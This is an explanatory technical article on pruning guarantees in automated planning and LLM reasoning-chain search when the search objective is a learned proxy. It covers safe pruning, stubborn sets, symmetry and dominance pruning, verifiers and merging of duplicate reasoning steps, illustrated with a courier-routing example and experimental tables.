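# Pruning plans and reasoning chains when the objective is a learned proxy

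## What a pruning guarantee promises, and for which objective

Automated planning is the field of computer science that studies how to find a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Route planners do this, as do programs that control lifts or solve sliding puzzles. In the 2020s, researchers began to treat the reasoning of large language models in a similar way. The model writes its answer as a series of steps, and a search program chooses among alternative steps. In both fields, there are far more possible sequences than a computer can examine, so the search prunes, which means it discards a sequence, or the beginning of one, without exploring it further.

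Some pruning rules come with a proof that they never discard every good solution. Such a proof always refers to a stated objective, such as the total cost of the plan. Many systems now search with a learned proxy instead, a function that engineers fitted to data because computing the true goal directly was impossible or impractical. The proof still holds, but for the proxy. How much of the guarantee carries over to the true goal depends on the kind of guarantee and on how the search uses the learned function.

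### Search as a tree of partial plans

Suppose a courier has ten parcels and can visit the ten addresses in any order. The planner starts at the root of a tree, which represents an empty route. Ten branches leave the root, one for each possible first stop, and each leads to nine more. A path from the root to any point inside the tree is a partial plan, and a complete route that the search could return is a candidate plan. Ten stops give 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 routes. Twenty stops give about 2.4 × 10^18, which would take a computer about 77 years to check at a billion routes per second.

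Planners reduce the work with a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost from a state to the goal. A*, the best-known algorithm of this kind, always continues from the state where the cost so far plus the estimate is lowest. If the heuristic is admissible, meaning it never overestimates, A* returns an optimal plan. But *Probably Approximately Correct Heuristic Search* (Stern, Felner and Holte, 2011) cites earlier work showing that in many domains even an almost perfect heuristic leaves too many states to examine if the planner must prove that its plan is optimal.

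Reasoning is a search with the same structure. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give a shopping problem (three pairs of shoes at $40, two shirts at $20, ten per cent off) that a model solves in six written steps. The state is the question together with the steps so far, an action is writing one more step, and the search ends when the model states an answer or the computing budget runs out. A finished sequence of steps is called a reasoning chain.

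Branches are harder to count in reasoning chains, because the next step can be any piece of text. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) treats the set of possible steps as impossible to enumerate and has the language model propose a handful. Even six proposals at each point make 6^6 = 46,656 chains of six steps and about 60 million chains of ten, and every step requires running the model. Sampling also leaves out any continuation the model never proposes, so a guarantee about pruning sampled chains covers only what the model wrote.

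### What can survive the cut

To illustrate the guarantees, suppose the courier has five complete routes to choose from. The firm counts each broken parcel as four minutes of delay, so a route's true cost is its time in minutes plus four times the number of parcels broken. The firm will accept any route with a true cost of at most 16.

| Route | Minutes | Breakages | True cost | Satisfactory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
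| A | 10 | 3 | 22 | no |
| B | 12 | 0 | 12 | yes, and optimal |
| C | 12 | 2 | 20 | no |
| D | 15 | 0 | 15 | yes |
| E | 18 | 1 | 22 | no |

The weakest guarantee worth having is that some satisfactory solution survives pruning. A rule that keeps only A and D meets it. Stern, Felner and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-based bounded-cost search and Anytime Non-Parametric A*, define the corresponding task, bounded-cost search, as finding any solution that costs strictly less than a given number C as fast as possible. The search can stop once it finds one. If costs are whole numbers, the courier's limit of 16 is equivalent to C = 17.

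The threshold is often relative to the optimal cost. An algorithm is "w-admissible" if the plan it returns always costs at most w times the optimum. In the courier example, w = 1.25 allows any plan with a cost up to 15, which again means B or D. The algorithm can guarantee this without computing the optimal cost. An admissible heuristic gives a lower bound on that cost, and the search can stop once the best plan found so far costs at most w times the bound.

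A stronger guarantee is that at least one optimal plan survives, and planning researchers call a rule with this property safe. The definition comes from *Efficient Stubborn Sets* (Wehrle and Helmert). *Some Orders Are Important* (Katz, Lee and colleagues, 2024) restates it as the condition that, from every state, an optimal solution has the same cost in the pruned tree as in the full one. Because the condition covers every state, a planner can apply the rule again at any state the search reaches. Of the five routes, a safe rule has to keep B and may discard the other four.

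The strongest guarantee is that all optimal plans survive. This matters when the stated cost leaves something out, though it adds nothing in the five-route example, where B is the only optimal route. Katz and colleagues mention action models with missing conditions, and users whose preferences are not in the model. They give a minimal case with three actions, which can be restated for a courier who must load the van before driving and may phone the customer at any time. Three orders are possible: load, drive, phone; phone, load, drive; load, phone, drive. All cost the same, so a safe rule may keep only the one that begins with the phone call. If the customer would rather hear from the courier after the van has left, the rule has pruned the only suitable plan while still meeting the definition of safe. For such uses, Katz and colleagues define a stricter notion of safety, under which an equivalent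 plan must survive for every plan, optimal or not, and the user decides which differences in order count.

*Reinforcing the World's Edge* (2026) describes a rule that finds the elements shared by every successful run in a sample and discards any candidate that lacks one of them. The rule preserves every optimal success if the process that generated the sample could have produced each of them. Otherwise, the guarantee covers only the successes that had some chance of appearing in the sample, and the rule can discard an optimal plan of an unfamiliar kind because it lacks an element that all the familiar ones contain.

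Each stronger guarantee implies the weaker ones, as long as the optimum is satisfactory, but the reverse does not hold. For example, a rule that keeps only D preserves a satisfactory route but loses the optimal one. Many useful rules provide none of these guarantees. The planner FF considers only "helpful actions", a set of promising next moves, and *The FF Planning System* (2011) states that this restriction does not preserve completeness, so it may remove every solution. FF makes one quick attempt with the restriction and, if that fails, restores completeness by starting a full search without it.

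### Survival with a stated probability

Between a proof and mere hope lies a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. In their 2011 paper Stern and colleagues require of an algorithm that

Pr( cost(S) ≤ (1 + ε) · h*(S) ) > 1 − δ,

where S is a randomly drawn problem, cost(S) the cost of the plan that the algorithm returns for it, and h*(S) the cost of the best plan. The number ε sets how far from the optimum a plan may lie, and δ how often the algorithm may miss that mark. Strict guarantees are the special case δ = 0.

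They tested this on the 15-puzzle, which has fifteen numbered tiles in a four-by-four frame. They solved 1,000 random puzzles optimally and recorded the ratio of the true optimal cost to the heuristic's estimate for each. For a new puzzle with an estimate of 50 moves, a 60-move solution is within 10% of the optimum if the optimum is at least 60/1.1 moves, or about 1.09 times the estimate. More than 90% of the sampled puzzles had a ratio that high, so the search may stop with 90% confidence. A 70-move solution would require a ratio of 1.27, which few puzzles reach, so the search would have to continue. Requiring 95% confidence instead of certainty reduced the number of expanded states by a factor of about three.

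The probability applies to the population of problems and does not guarantee anything about a particular puzzle. It no longer holds if new problems come from a different source than the calibration set. It can also fall as the plan gets longer. Stern and colleagues cite a formula by Ernandes and Gori for A* with a learned heuristic. If the heuristic overestimates with probability p at each state, the search returns an optimal plan with probability (1 − p)^d, where d is the number of steps on an optimal path. With an error rate of 1% and a path of fifty steps, that probability is 0.99^50, or about 61%.

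*Conformal Autoregressive Generation* (2023) applies the idea to generated text. The method runs a search that keeps a limited number of sequences, then uses examples with known correct sequences to decide which of the remaining ones to return as a set. The set contains the correct sequence with a stated probability, which must account for cases where the search has already discarded that sequence. The guarantee does not cover which member of the set is correct.

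### Verifiers, best-of-N and beam search

A route planner can calculate the length of a partial route, but nobody can calculate an equivalent for a partial mathematical argument, so searches over reasoning chains rely on a verifier, a model that scores reasoning. An outcome value model predicts whether a chain will end in a correct answer, and its training data need only record which finished answers were right. A process reward model, or PRM, scores single steps and needs a label for each. Human annotators can supply these labels, but this is expensive. According to *ScalePRM* (2025), the widely used PRM800K dataset took 800,000 step labels to cover 12,000 problems. The cheaper method, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces through a series of systems, is to have a language model finish the chain several times from the step being labelled. If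 six of eight continuations reach the known answer, the step gets the label 0.75. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of verifier. The usual kind is a network that turns the question and the steps so far into a score r between 0 and 1, and training reduces the mismatch between r and the label y, typically measured as −y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r). The other kind first writes a critique of the step and then derives the score from the probability of the word "yes".

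The two sources of labels measure different things. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) separates PRMs that estimate the chance of eventual success from PRMs that judge the step itself. Cinquin and colleagues define the true value of a partial chain as 1 if any continuation leads to a correct solution with valid steps, and 0 otherwise. A label made from sampled continuations is instead an average over what one particular model tends to write. If a partial chain has a correct ending with valid steps that the model finds once in a hundred tries, its true value is 1 but its label will be close to 0, and a search that prunes by that score will discard it. The opposite error also occurs, because a false step can get a high label if the model later corrects it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) finds such labels noisy and highly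 sensitive to the model that does the sampling.

Two procedures use these scores. Best-of-N draws N complete answers independently and returns the one with the highest score. With a PRM, the program must first combine the step scores into one number. Xiao and Zhu suggest taking the average, or taking the minimum on the grounds that a chain is only as sound as its weakest step. Best-of-N discards answers only after all N are complete, so it never cuts a partial chain.

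Beam search holds a fixed number of partial chains, called the beam. At each step, it has the model generate several continuations of each chain, scores them all, keeps the highest-scoring ones up to the fixed number and permanently deletes the rest. In one configuration that Cinquin and colleagues tested, the beam held four chains with six continuations each. This requires scoring at most 24 continuations per step, or 240 over ten steps, whereas the full tree would have 60 million chains. But Stern and colleagues, in the 2014 paper, place beam search variants among the "any solution" algorithms, which guarantee no bound on the quality of the solution they return. A single low score at an early step can remove the only chain that would have succeeded, and Cinquin and colleagues found that PRM scores are least reliable early in a chain.

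### Learned guide and learned goal

A search can use a learned function as a guide or as a goal, and errors in the function have very different consequences in the two roles. A learned guide only steers or prunes the search, and something else checks finished plans against the true goal. When the function is a learned goal, it also determines the final choice, with no check afterward.

Planning offers clear examples of a heuristic used as a guide. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), language models wrote heuristics as Python programs, one for each family of planning problems, and the resulting planner solved more tasks than it did with established general-purpose heuristics. The planner uses the heuristic only to choose where to search next. It computes exactly whether an action is possible and whether the goal is reached, so a bad heuristic cannot make it accept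 a plan that fails. A bad heuristic can still make it accept a suboptimal plan, because checking that a plan reaches the goal does not show whether a better one exists. For example, A* may return a valid but suboptimal plan if its heuristic overestimates.

*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap. A language model writes both the heuristic and a proof that the heuristic never overestimates, and a small checking program in the proof assistant Lean accepts or rejects the proof, so the guarantee of an optimal plan no longer depends on trusting the model. Across thirteen problem families, the system solved 348 tasks, while Scorpion, a leading conventional planner, solved 272.

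Exact checks of this kind are scarce outside planning. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) lists code with a test suite, proofs with a proof assistant, and numerical answers with an answer key. It adds that a finite test suite is itself a proxy, since wrong code can pass it. Where no exact check exists, the highest-scoring candidate is chosen. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) notes that a proof checker certifies a statement, whereas a learned reward model predicts quality and may err.

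Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, ran an experiment that isolates the role of the final judge. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 school-level mathematics questions. For 77.2% of the questions at least one answer was correct; this share is the coverage, and no method of selection can exceed it. Hou then changed only the judge that picked one answer from each set:

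| Final judge | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Exact checker | 77.2% |
| Exact checker with 10% of its verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Majority vote among the 32 answers | 45.5% |
| Exact checker with 30% of its verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| Check of the answer's format only | 21.3% |
| No selection (a single answer) | 20.9% |

A 10% error rate in the checker lowers accuracy by 24 percentage points, mostly because wrong answers far outnumber correct ones. If one answer in 32 is correct, the checker accepts on average 0.9 correct answers and 3.1 wrong ones, so a pick from the accepted answers is usually wrong. This is a small, single-author study that uses artificial noise instead of a trained verifier, whose errors would follow different patterns. It still shows that a candidate set can contain the right answer for three questions in four while the system returns it for only one in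 five.

Drawing more answers does not make up for a weak judge. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that coverage kept rising with the number of samples, while selection by majority vote or by a reward model levelled off before 100 samples. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves the underlying point with a toy task in which the model proposes each of M possible actions equally often, and all but one are sound. However many samples one draws, their frequencies don't reveal which action is bad. That information has to come from outside, through tests, proof checking or a reviewer with relevant knowledge.

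Whether a learned function is a guide or a goal depends on how the system uses it. The same PRM is a guide when it guides a beam search over programs that must then pass an exact check, and a goal when it picks the answer a user will read. A guide's errors can also be serious, because the final check cannot recover plans that the search deleted. But if the check covers everything the user cares about, a search that has deleted every satisfactory plan returns nothing, so the operator knows it failed, whereas a system with a learned goal still returns an answer, with no warning that it is unsatisfactory.

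### The five routes under a learned cost

Now suppose the courier's planner learned its cost function from delivery records that include times but not breakages, so the learned cost of a route is the number of minutes it takes. By this measure, A is best at 10, B and C tie at 12, D takes 15, and E takes 18.

A rule that keeps only the fastest route, A, and discards the other four meets the strongest guarantee under the learned cost, because A is the only optimum. Under the true cost, the same rule removes both satisfactory routes, B and D, and keeps one that costs 22 against a limit of 16. A rule can therefore meet the strongest guarantee for the proxy without meeting even the weakest one for the true goal, even if the proof is correct. A looser guarantee doesn't solve this. A search that guarantees a plan within 25% of the shortest time may return A, B or C, and A's true cost is 83% above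 the optimum.

What happens next depends on the role of the learned cost. If it is only a guide, the firm computes the true cost of A, rejects it and learns that the search has failed. It can then prune less. Keeping the two fastest routes, with a coin toss to settle the tie between B and C, preserves B with probability one half; keeping the three fastest preserves it for certain, and the check picks it out at a true cost of 12. (Keeping C as well is pointless in hindsight, because B is as fast and breaks less, but a planner that sees only minutes cannot tell them apart.)

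If the learned cost is also the planner's objective, pruning less doesn't change the result. The planner returns A whether it chooses from the three fastest routes or all five, as long as A is among them. A faulty rule that pruned A by accident would lead to a better route, because the planner would then choose B or C, whose true costs of 12 and 20 are both lower than A's 22.

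## Removing duplicate, symmetric and reordered plans

Routes B and C take 12 minutes each, so a planner whose cost function counts only minutes gains nothing by keeping both. Planning problems contain a lot of this redundancy. Nebel and Mattmüller (2018), in *Principles of AI Planning*, give the example of Gripper, a standard test problem in which a robot carries balls from one room to another. Even if the heuristic is off by only a small constant, A* explores every possible order of carrying the balls, although the order doesn't affect the result.

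Three pruning rules remove such waste. Duplicate detection keeps one of several paths to the same state, symmetry reduction keeps one of several states that differ only in their labels, and partial-order reduction avoids trying independent actions in every order. Each rule must define when two plans count as the same. If the objective is learned, the rule's guarantee holds for the true goal only as far as the true goal also treats those plans as the same.

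### Safe successor pruning

A successor-pruning function determines which actions the planner tries in each state. Let app(s) be the set of actions possible in state s, and succ(s) the subset that the planner tries. In this notation, the safety condition from Wehrle and Helmert is

h\*_succ(s) = h\*(s) for every state s,

where h\*(s) is the cost of the cheapest plan from s, and h\*_succ(s) is the same cost when the planner may use only the actions in succ everywhere.

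They also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check. In every non-goal state s from which the goal is reachable, succ(s) must contain the first action of at least one "strongly optimal" plan, meaning a lowest-cost plan with as few zero-cost actions as possible. The rest of that plan is strongly optimal from the next state, so the same argument applies at each step until the goal. Without the requirement on zero-cost actions, a rule could keep only actions that lead the planner in a circle at zero cost, even though each one begins some optimal plan.

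Strictly, the definition covers only rules that depend on s alone. Duplicate detection and the usual forms of symmetry reduction also depend on which states the search has already generated. For them, the corresponding requirement is that the search as a whole still finds a plan of cost h\*(s₀) from the starting state s₀.

### Two paths to the same state

Suppose the courier has visited addresses 1, 2 and 3 and is now at 3. The remaining stops and the time they will take are the same whether the order was 1, 2, 3 or 2, 1, 3. If the two beginnings took times g₁ and g₂, with g₁ ≤ g₂, then any continuation that takes time c gives totals of g₁ + c ≤ g₂ + c, so the planner can discard the slower beginning. If it finds the faster one later, it has to replace the stored path and update everything it built on that path.

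A state consists of the set of addresses visited and the current address. Ten stops therefore produce 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 states after the start, compared with 3,628,800 routes. Twenty stops produce about 10.5 million states, compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁸ routes.

The proof assumes that the state determines which actions remain possible and what they will cost, and that the total cost is a sum. A learned cost can violate these assumptions. If a neural network takes the whole route as input and returns one number, the beginning with the higher cost may lead to the better complete route, so duplicate detection may discard the best route even as measured by the proxy.

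### States that differ only in their labels

If the courier firm has two identical vans, a plan that sends van 1 north and van 2 south has an equivalent plan with the vans swapped. Wehrle, Helmert and colleagues define a structural symmetry in *Integrating Partial Order Reduction and Symmetry Elimination for Cost-Optimal Classical Planning* as a relabelling σ of the facts and actions in a planning problem. It must leave the goal unchanged and map each action to one with the same cost and correspondingly relabelled preconditions and effects.

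A symmetry σ maps a plan π from state s to a plan σ(π) from σ(s) with the same cost. The two states therefore have the same optimal cost, and the planner needs to explore only one of them. It computes a standard representative for each group of symmetric states and discards a new state if it has already generated one with the same representative. The planner can also prune actions directly, by keeping only one of several actions that σ maps onto each other, but this is guaranteed to be safe only if σ leaves the current state unchanged.

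Removing symmetric plans requires them to have equal costs, and a learned model can misjudge whether they do. A model fitted to delivery records might predict 12.01 minutes for van 1 and 12.03 for van 2 on the same trip, even if the vans are identical. The planner then no longer treats them as interchangeable, so it does more work but loses no plans. It is more serious when the model misses a real difference. If van 2 has worse suspension and the model has no input for it, both vans get the same predicted cost, and the planner may discard the plan that puts the glassware in van 1.

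### Independent actions in one order

Partial-order reduction came to planning from program verification, where researchers use it to avoid checking every interleaving of independent processes. Its main tool is the stubborn set, a set of actions such that the planner can safely postpone every action outside it. According to Wehrle and Helmert (2012), in *About Partial Order Reduction in Planning and Computer Aided Verification*, a set T is a strong stubborn set in state s if it meets three conditions:

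1. T includes at least one action from every path from s to the goal.
2. For each action in T that is not yet possible, T contains a group of actions of which at least one must come before it on any path to the goal.
3. For each action in T that is already possible, T contains every action that interferes with it and could still be part of a path to the goal.

Two actions interfere if one can make the other impossible, or if carrying them out in a different order can lead to a different state.

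*An Atom-Centric Perspective on Stubborn Sets* (Röger, Helmert and colleagues, 2020) describes how planners build such a set. The program picks one unmet goal condition and adds every action that achieves it. It then checks each action it has added. If the action is possible in s, the program adds the actions that interfere with it. Otherwise, it picks one of the action's unmet preconditions and adds every action that achieves that precondition. It stops when there is nothing more to add, and the search tries only the actions in the set that are possible in s.

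In the loading, driving and phoning example, the goal is that the van has arrived and the customer has had a call. If the program starts from the call, it adds "phone" to its set. Phoning is possible at once and interferes with nothing, so the search tries only that. If the program starts from the arrival, it adds "drive", which is not yet possible, so it also adds "load", and the search begins by loading. Both choices are safe, but they preserve different orders, and an implementation detail determines which one the program makes. Planner developers select among the possible sets for speed and pruning power, not for the user's convenience.

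The safety proof shows that an action in T can be moved to the front of a strongly optimal plan. Let o₁, …, oₙ be a strongly optimal plan from s, and let o_k be its first action in T. If o_k were not possible in s, T would contain an earlier action of the plan that helps to enable it. If o_k interfered with an earlier action, that action would also be in T. Both contradict the choice of o_k as the first action in T. The planner can therefore carry out o_k first and the others afterwards, with the same final state and total cost. The reordered plan is also strongly optimal and begins with an action in T, which is the sufficient condition given above.

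One missed interaction is enough to break this argument. Wehrle and Helmert found one in an earlier rule called expansion core. In their counterexample, one action needs a condition that another destroys, as if the courier had to hand over a parcel before locking the door. Because the rule did not account for this, the planner tried only the second action and could no longer reach the goal. Sievers and Wehrle note in *On Weak Stubborn Sets in Classical Planning* that a planner that assumes too much interference prunes less, and so takes longer, but remains safe. So if engineers have learned the action model from data and are unsure whether two actions interact, they should assume that they do.

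How much the rules save depends heavily on the problem. Wehrle, Helmert and colleagues ran A* on 1,396 competition problems with a limit of 30 minutes each:

| Pruning | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None beyond plain A* | 762 |
| Stubborn sets | 805 |
| Symmetry reduction | 828 |
| Both | 859 |

In Gripper, symmetry reduction cut the number of expanded states from about 13 million to 322, while stubborn sets saved nothing, presumably because picking up one ball interferes with picking up another in the same gripper. In Parcprinter, a printer-scheduling problem, stubborn sets cut the number from about 299,000 to 208, and symmetry reduction had no effect. *DecStar* (Gnad, Torralba and Shleyfman, 2023) reports less pruning in the 2023 planning competition. Its planner detected symmetries in 56 of the 220 problems in the optimal track, and its stubborn sets pruned anything in only 10. The planner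 switches stubborn sets off if they have pruned too little after 1,000 expanded states, because computing them takes time.

### When the true goal treats the plans as equal

These guarantees carry over to the true goal under two conditions. The rule must keep at least one plan from every group it treats as equal, and all plans within a group must have the same true cost. If both hold, a truly optimal plan survives pruning, even if the learned cost is otherwise wrong. If the second condition holds only approximately, with true costs within each group differing by at most ε, the best surviving plan has a true cost at most ε above the optimum.

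Stubborn sets in the form given above do well on the first condition because their definition doesn't refer to cost. The argument for moving an action to the front applies to any plan, whatever its cost, so some reordering of every plan survives pruning. The same pruned tree therefore preserves an optimum for every objective that adds up a fixed cost per action, including a true goal of that form that nobody has written down. Engineers can retrain the learned cost without re-examining this pruning.

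Some later versions give up this property to prune more. The generalized strong stubborn sets in Wehrle and Helmert (2014) need only preserve one strongly optimal plan. Sievers and Wehrle give an example with two separate three-action plans, each of cost 3. The generalized definition allows the planner to begin by trying only the first action of one plan. The planner can still carry out the other plan afterwards, but the total cost is then 4 because the first action was wasted. This is harmless if any plan of cost 3 will do. But if the learned cost has produced a false tie and the discarded plan serves the true goal better, the search has lost the better plan.

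Duplicate detection also requires the proxy and the true goal to rank two beginnings in the same order, because when their proxy scores differ, the rule keeps the better-scoring one. This makes duplicate detection a simple case of dominance, where one plan is at least as good as another in everything that counts.

Routes B and C show what happens when the true goal is not indifferent. Suppose they visit the same addresses in the same order and differ only in how the courier loads the van: B puts the glassware on top, and C puts it underneath. The learned cost is 12 minutes for both. If the planner's state records only which parcels are in the van, all three rules can discard B:

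- The two loading orders lead to the same recorded state, so duplicate detection keeps whichever the search finds first.
- The parcels have the same recorded properties if they go to the same address, so exchanging their labels is a symmetry.
- Loading one parcel doesn't interfere with loading the other, so partial-order reduction needs only one order.

If the rule removes B, the search keeps a plan with a true cost of 20 and loses one with a true cost of 12. A final check of the three fastest remaining routes, A, C and D, against the true goal picks D at 15, which is satisfactory but not optimal. Keeping more routes for the final check doesn't recover B, because the rule removed it before the planner ranked any routes. The fix is to record the stacking order in the state and make the loading actions depend on it, even if the learned cost doesn't use it.

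### Orders that matter to the user

Katz and colleagues' stricter notion of safety is meant for cases such as a planetary rover, whose operators may want it to sample soil before it takes a picture, or a factory where some products have priority. They work on top-quality planning, which looks for all plans up to a given cost so that the user can choose among them. The user marks a set X of actions whose relative order matters, and two plans count as equal only if they contain the same actions and carry out the marked ones in the same order.

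For this, stubborn sets must meet an additional condition. If T contains a marked action that is possible now, it must contain all the marked actions. In the courier example, suppose the user marks "drive" and "phone". A stubborn set that starts from "phone" must then also include "drive". Since driving is not yet possible, the set must include "load" as well, so the search tries both loading and phoning. This keeps the plan in which the call comes after the drive. Adding "drive" to the finished set would not have been enough, because the search could not carry it out yet and would still begin only with the call.

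The proof changes very little. If the action that moves to the front is marked, no marked action can come before it in the plan, because that earlier action would also have been in T. The marked actions therefore stay in the same order.

Katz and colleagues tested the method on 1,555 problems, where the planner had to find all the optimal plans that differed in this sense. Finding all the optimal plans and then filtering them solved 450 problems, while pruning with the additional condition solved 516. In the most extreme case, four million plans shrank to eight. The researchers chose the marked actions by hand for each type of problem, so the experiment measures speed and not whether users can name the orders they care about. If a user forgets to mark a preference, the method protects it no better than ordinary pruning does.

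### Merging reasoning steps with the same meaning

Language models produce many duplicates too, but rarely word for word. A model may write "3+4=7" in one chain and "4+3=7" in another, and a search that compares text will continue both. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) calls this over-exploration and proposes FETCH, which includes a step that merges such states.

Each time the search generates several next steps, an embedding model turns each resulting partial chain into a vector, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. A clustering algorithm then joins chains whose vectors lie within a set distance. Each cluster becomes a single node, which takes the highest verifier score among its members. Merging chains this way is milder than deleting them, because the search can still continue from the individual members, starting with the highest-scoring one, and a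 member is lost only if the search ends before reaching it.

A standard embedding model worked poorly at first because it paid too little attention to numbers. Wang and colleagues trained it further on about 100,000 pairs of steps for each dataset, with labels from one of two sources. One source was a language model that answered whether the two steps meant the same. The other compared how likely the reasoning model was to write the same continuations after either state:

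δ = average over k of | p(aₖ | sᵢ) − p(aₖ | sⱼ) |,

where a₁, …, a_K are continuations sampled from one of the two states sᵢ and sⱼ. A δ below 0.02 meant "same" and a δ above 0.08 meant "different". This resembles the requirement in duplicate detection that two states have the same future, but it is only an estimate, and it used just one or two continuations per pair.

The test for whether two steps are the same is therefore also a learned proxy. Wang and colleagues compared it with human judgements on 200 pairs from each of two datasets. The further training raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.88 on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, but only from 0.41 to 0.66 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model's judgements still differ from people's fairly often on the harder problems, where a small difference between two steps is more likely to matter.

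The table shows the effect of merging without the other improvements in FETCH. The searches are best-first search, which always continues the highest-scoring partial chain; beam search; a budgeted variant of A* that the paper calls Tree Search; and Monte Carlo tree search, which also uses trial continuations to decide where to search next. Tokens, the units of text that a model generates, are given in thousands per problem.

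| Search | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy | MATH tokens | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-first | 2.47 → 0.88 | 82.4% → 83.6% | 6.51 → 2.89 | 38.2% → 38.0% |
| Beam | 1.55 → 1.17 | 82.8% → 83.2% | 6.50 → 6.36 | 37.8% → 38.4% |
| Tree Search | 0.55 → 0.48 | 81.8% → 82.5% | 2.68 → 1.58 | 37.2% → 37.8% |
| Monte Carlo | 10.7 → 3.03 | 83.8% → 84.5% | 59.0 → 20.3 | 37.4% → 38.0% |

Merging reduced the amount of text in every case, by as much as 72% in the table and as little as 2%. Beam search saved the least because it continues a fixed number of chains whether or not they are duplicates. Across twelve comparisons, including those on a third dataset, GSM-Plus, accuracy rose in nine and fell in three, by at most 0.6 percentage points. With 1,319 problems in GSM8K and GSM-Plus and 500 in MATH, differences this small could be due to chance. The savings are well established for these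 models, which had only seven or eight billion parameters, but the gains in accuracy are not.

These numbers don't prove that merging is safe. Two chains can have nearly identical vectors and still differ in one digit that decides the answer. Wang and colleagues report that results changed little when they varied the clustering distance between 0.1 and 0.2, and even the untrained embedding model reached 82.7% with best-first search on GSM8K. The milder form of merging probably explains some of this tolerance, since it keeps a wrongly merged chain available for a while.

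### Duplicates as evidence in a majority vote

If the system returns the answer with the highest score, removing exact duplicates doesn't change the result, provided that duplicates get equal scores. But Wang and colleagues found that verifier scores vary considerably even among correct solutions to the same problem, partly because of wording. Each paraphrase of a wrong answer is therefore another chance for it to get a high score by luck. If each version has a 10% chance of outscoring the correct answer and the errors are independent, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight versions does. Giving a merged node the average score of its members would reduce this advantage. FETCH uses the maximum, which preserves the advantage but worked best in the paper's tests.

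Majority voting is different because it selects an answer only by how often it appears. Suppose a model writes ten chains. Six reach the answer 42 by the same argument in different words, and four reach 36 through four different mistakes. 42 wins the vote six to four. If the program merges chains with the same meaning and gives each remaining chain one vote, 36 wins four to one. In Hou's experiment, where majority voting more than doubled accuracy, counting each distinct answer once would have produced a tie on every question that received more than one distinct answer.

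The number of copies estimates how likely the model is to give an answer, and a program can merge states without losing that estimate if it keeps count. The probability of an answer a is

P(a) = Σₛ P(s) · P(a | s),

where the sum runs over the intermediate states s. If six of ten partial chains fall into one merged state, that state should carry six votes. If the program then samples two continuations from it and they end in different answers, each answer gets three. The estimate remains correct on average if the merged states really do have the same distribution of continuations, which is what δ is meant to test. A program that stops some chains early has to keep track of their votes in a similar way.

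Copies are strong evidence only if the program sampled them independently. If a beam search extends one partial chain into ten, all ten contain any mistake made in it, so together they may count for little more than one vote.

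## Removing plans that another plan dominates

Symmetry reduction and other rules against duplicates discard a plan only if an equivalent one remains. Dominance pruning also discards plans that have no equivalent, as long as the search keeps one that is at least as good. It can therefore remove much more, but it relies on the objective to compare different plans. If the objective is learned, its errors can make the search keep the worse plan, and the size of those errors determines how much worse that plan can be.

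### The replacement argument

Suppose the search has reached two states, s and t. State t dominates s if h\*(t) ≤ h\*(s), where h\* is again the cost of the cheapest plan from a state to the goal. Let g(s) and g(t) be the costs of the paths that led the search to these states. If t dominates s and g(t) ≤ g(s), the planner can discard s. Any complete plan that goes through s on this path costs at least g(s) + h\*(s), and

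g(t) + h\*(t) ≤ g(s) + h\*(s).

The path to t, followed by the lowest-cost plan from t, can therefore replace the plan through s without increasing the total cost. Duplicate detection is the special case in which s and t are the same state.

*Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (Thomas, Shimony and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which one state dominates another. It considers agents such as a delivery robot whose faster road is blocked for twenty minutes by a freight train. Arriving somewhere early dominates arriving there late, because the early robot can wait and then do whatever the late one would have done. This holds only if the place stays safe in the meantime. It also depends on the objective, which here is arrival time. If waiting drained a battery that the robot needed later, arriving early might no longer dominate.

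The definition above can fail when two states tie. Suppose a courier must scan a badge to open the depot gate, and the scan has zero cost. Let t be the state before the scan and s the state after it. They have the same path cost and remaining cost, so t dominates s. A planner that applied this definition would discard s immediately after generating it, and the courier would never get through the gate. The replacement argument fails here because the lowest-cost plan from t goes through s.

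*Simulation-Based Admissible Dominance Pruning* (Torralba and Hoffmann, 2015) rules this out with a second condition. When the remaining costs are equal, t dominates s only if a strongly optimal plan from t has no more zero-cost actions than one from s. The plan from the unscanned state has one more zero-cost action, so that state no longer dominates. Two states can still dominate each other if they have the same remaining cost and the same number of zero-cost actions. The planner may discard either of them but not both, so it compares each new state only with states it has kept.

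### Finding dominance by simulation

A planner with access to h\* would hardly need to search, so practical planners use conditions that imply dominance and are easier to check. Earlier planners compared states that were identical except that one had more of some resource, such as fuel. Torralba and Hoffmann use a more general relation called simulation, which comes from program verification. State t simulates s if t is a goal state whenever s is, and if t has a matching action for every action possible in s. The matching action must cost no more and must lead to a state that simulates the one reached from s. The planner can then match any plan from s step by step from t, so h\*(t) ≤ h\*(s).

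The program starts with all pairs of states, except those in which a non-goal state would have to simulate a goal state. It then deletes every pair that violates the condition on actions. Deleting pairs may cause others to violate the condition, so the program repeats this step until no pair does. A planning problem of realistic size has too many states for this method. With one truck, ten packages and twenty locations, there are about 3 × 10¹⁴. Torralba and Hoffmann therefore divide the problem into parts, such as the position of the truck and the position of each package, and compare positions within each part. In this example, the eleven parts together contain fewer than 5,000 pairs. One state dominates another if its position dominates the other's in every part.

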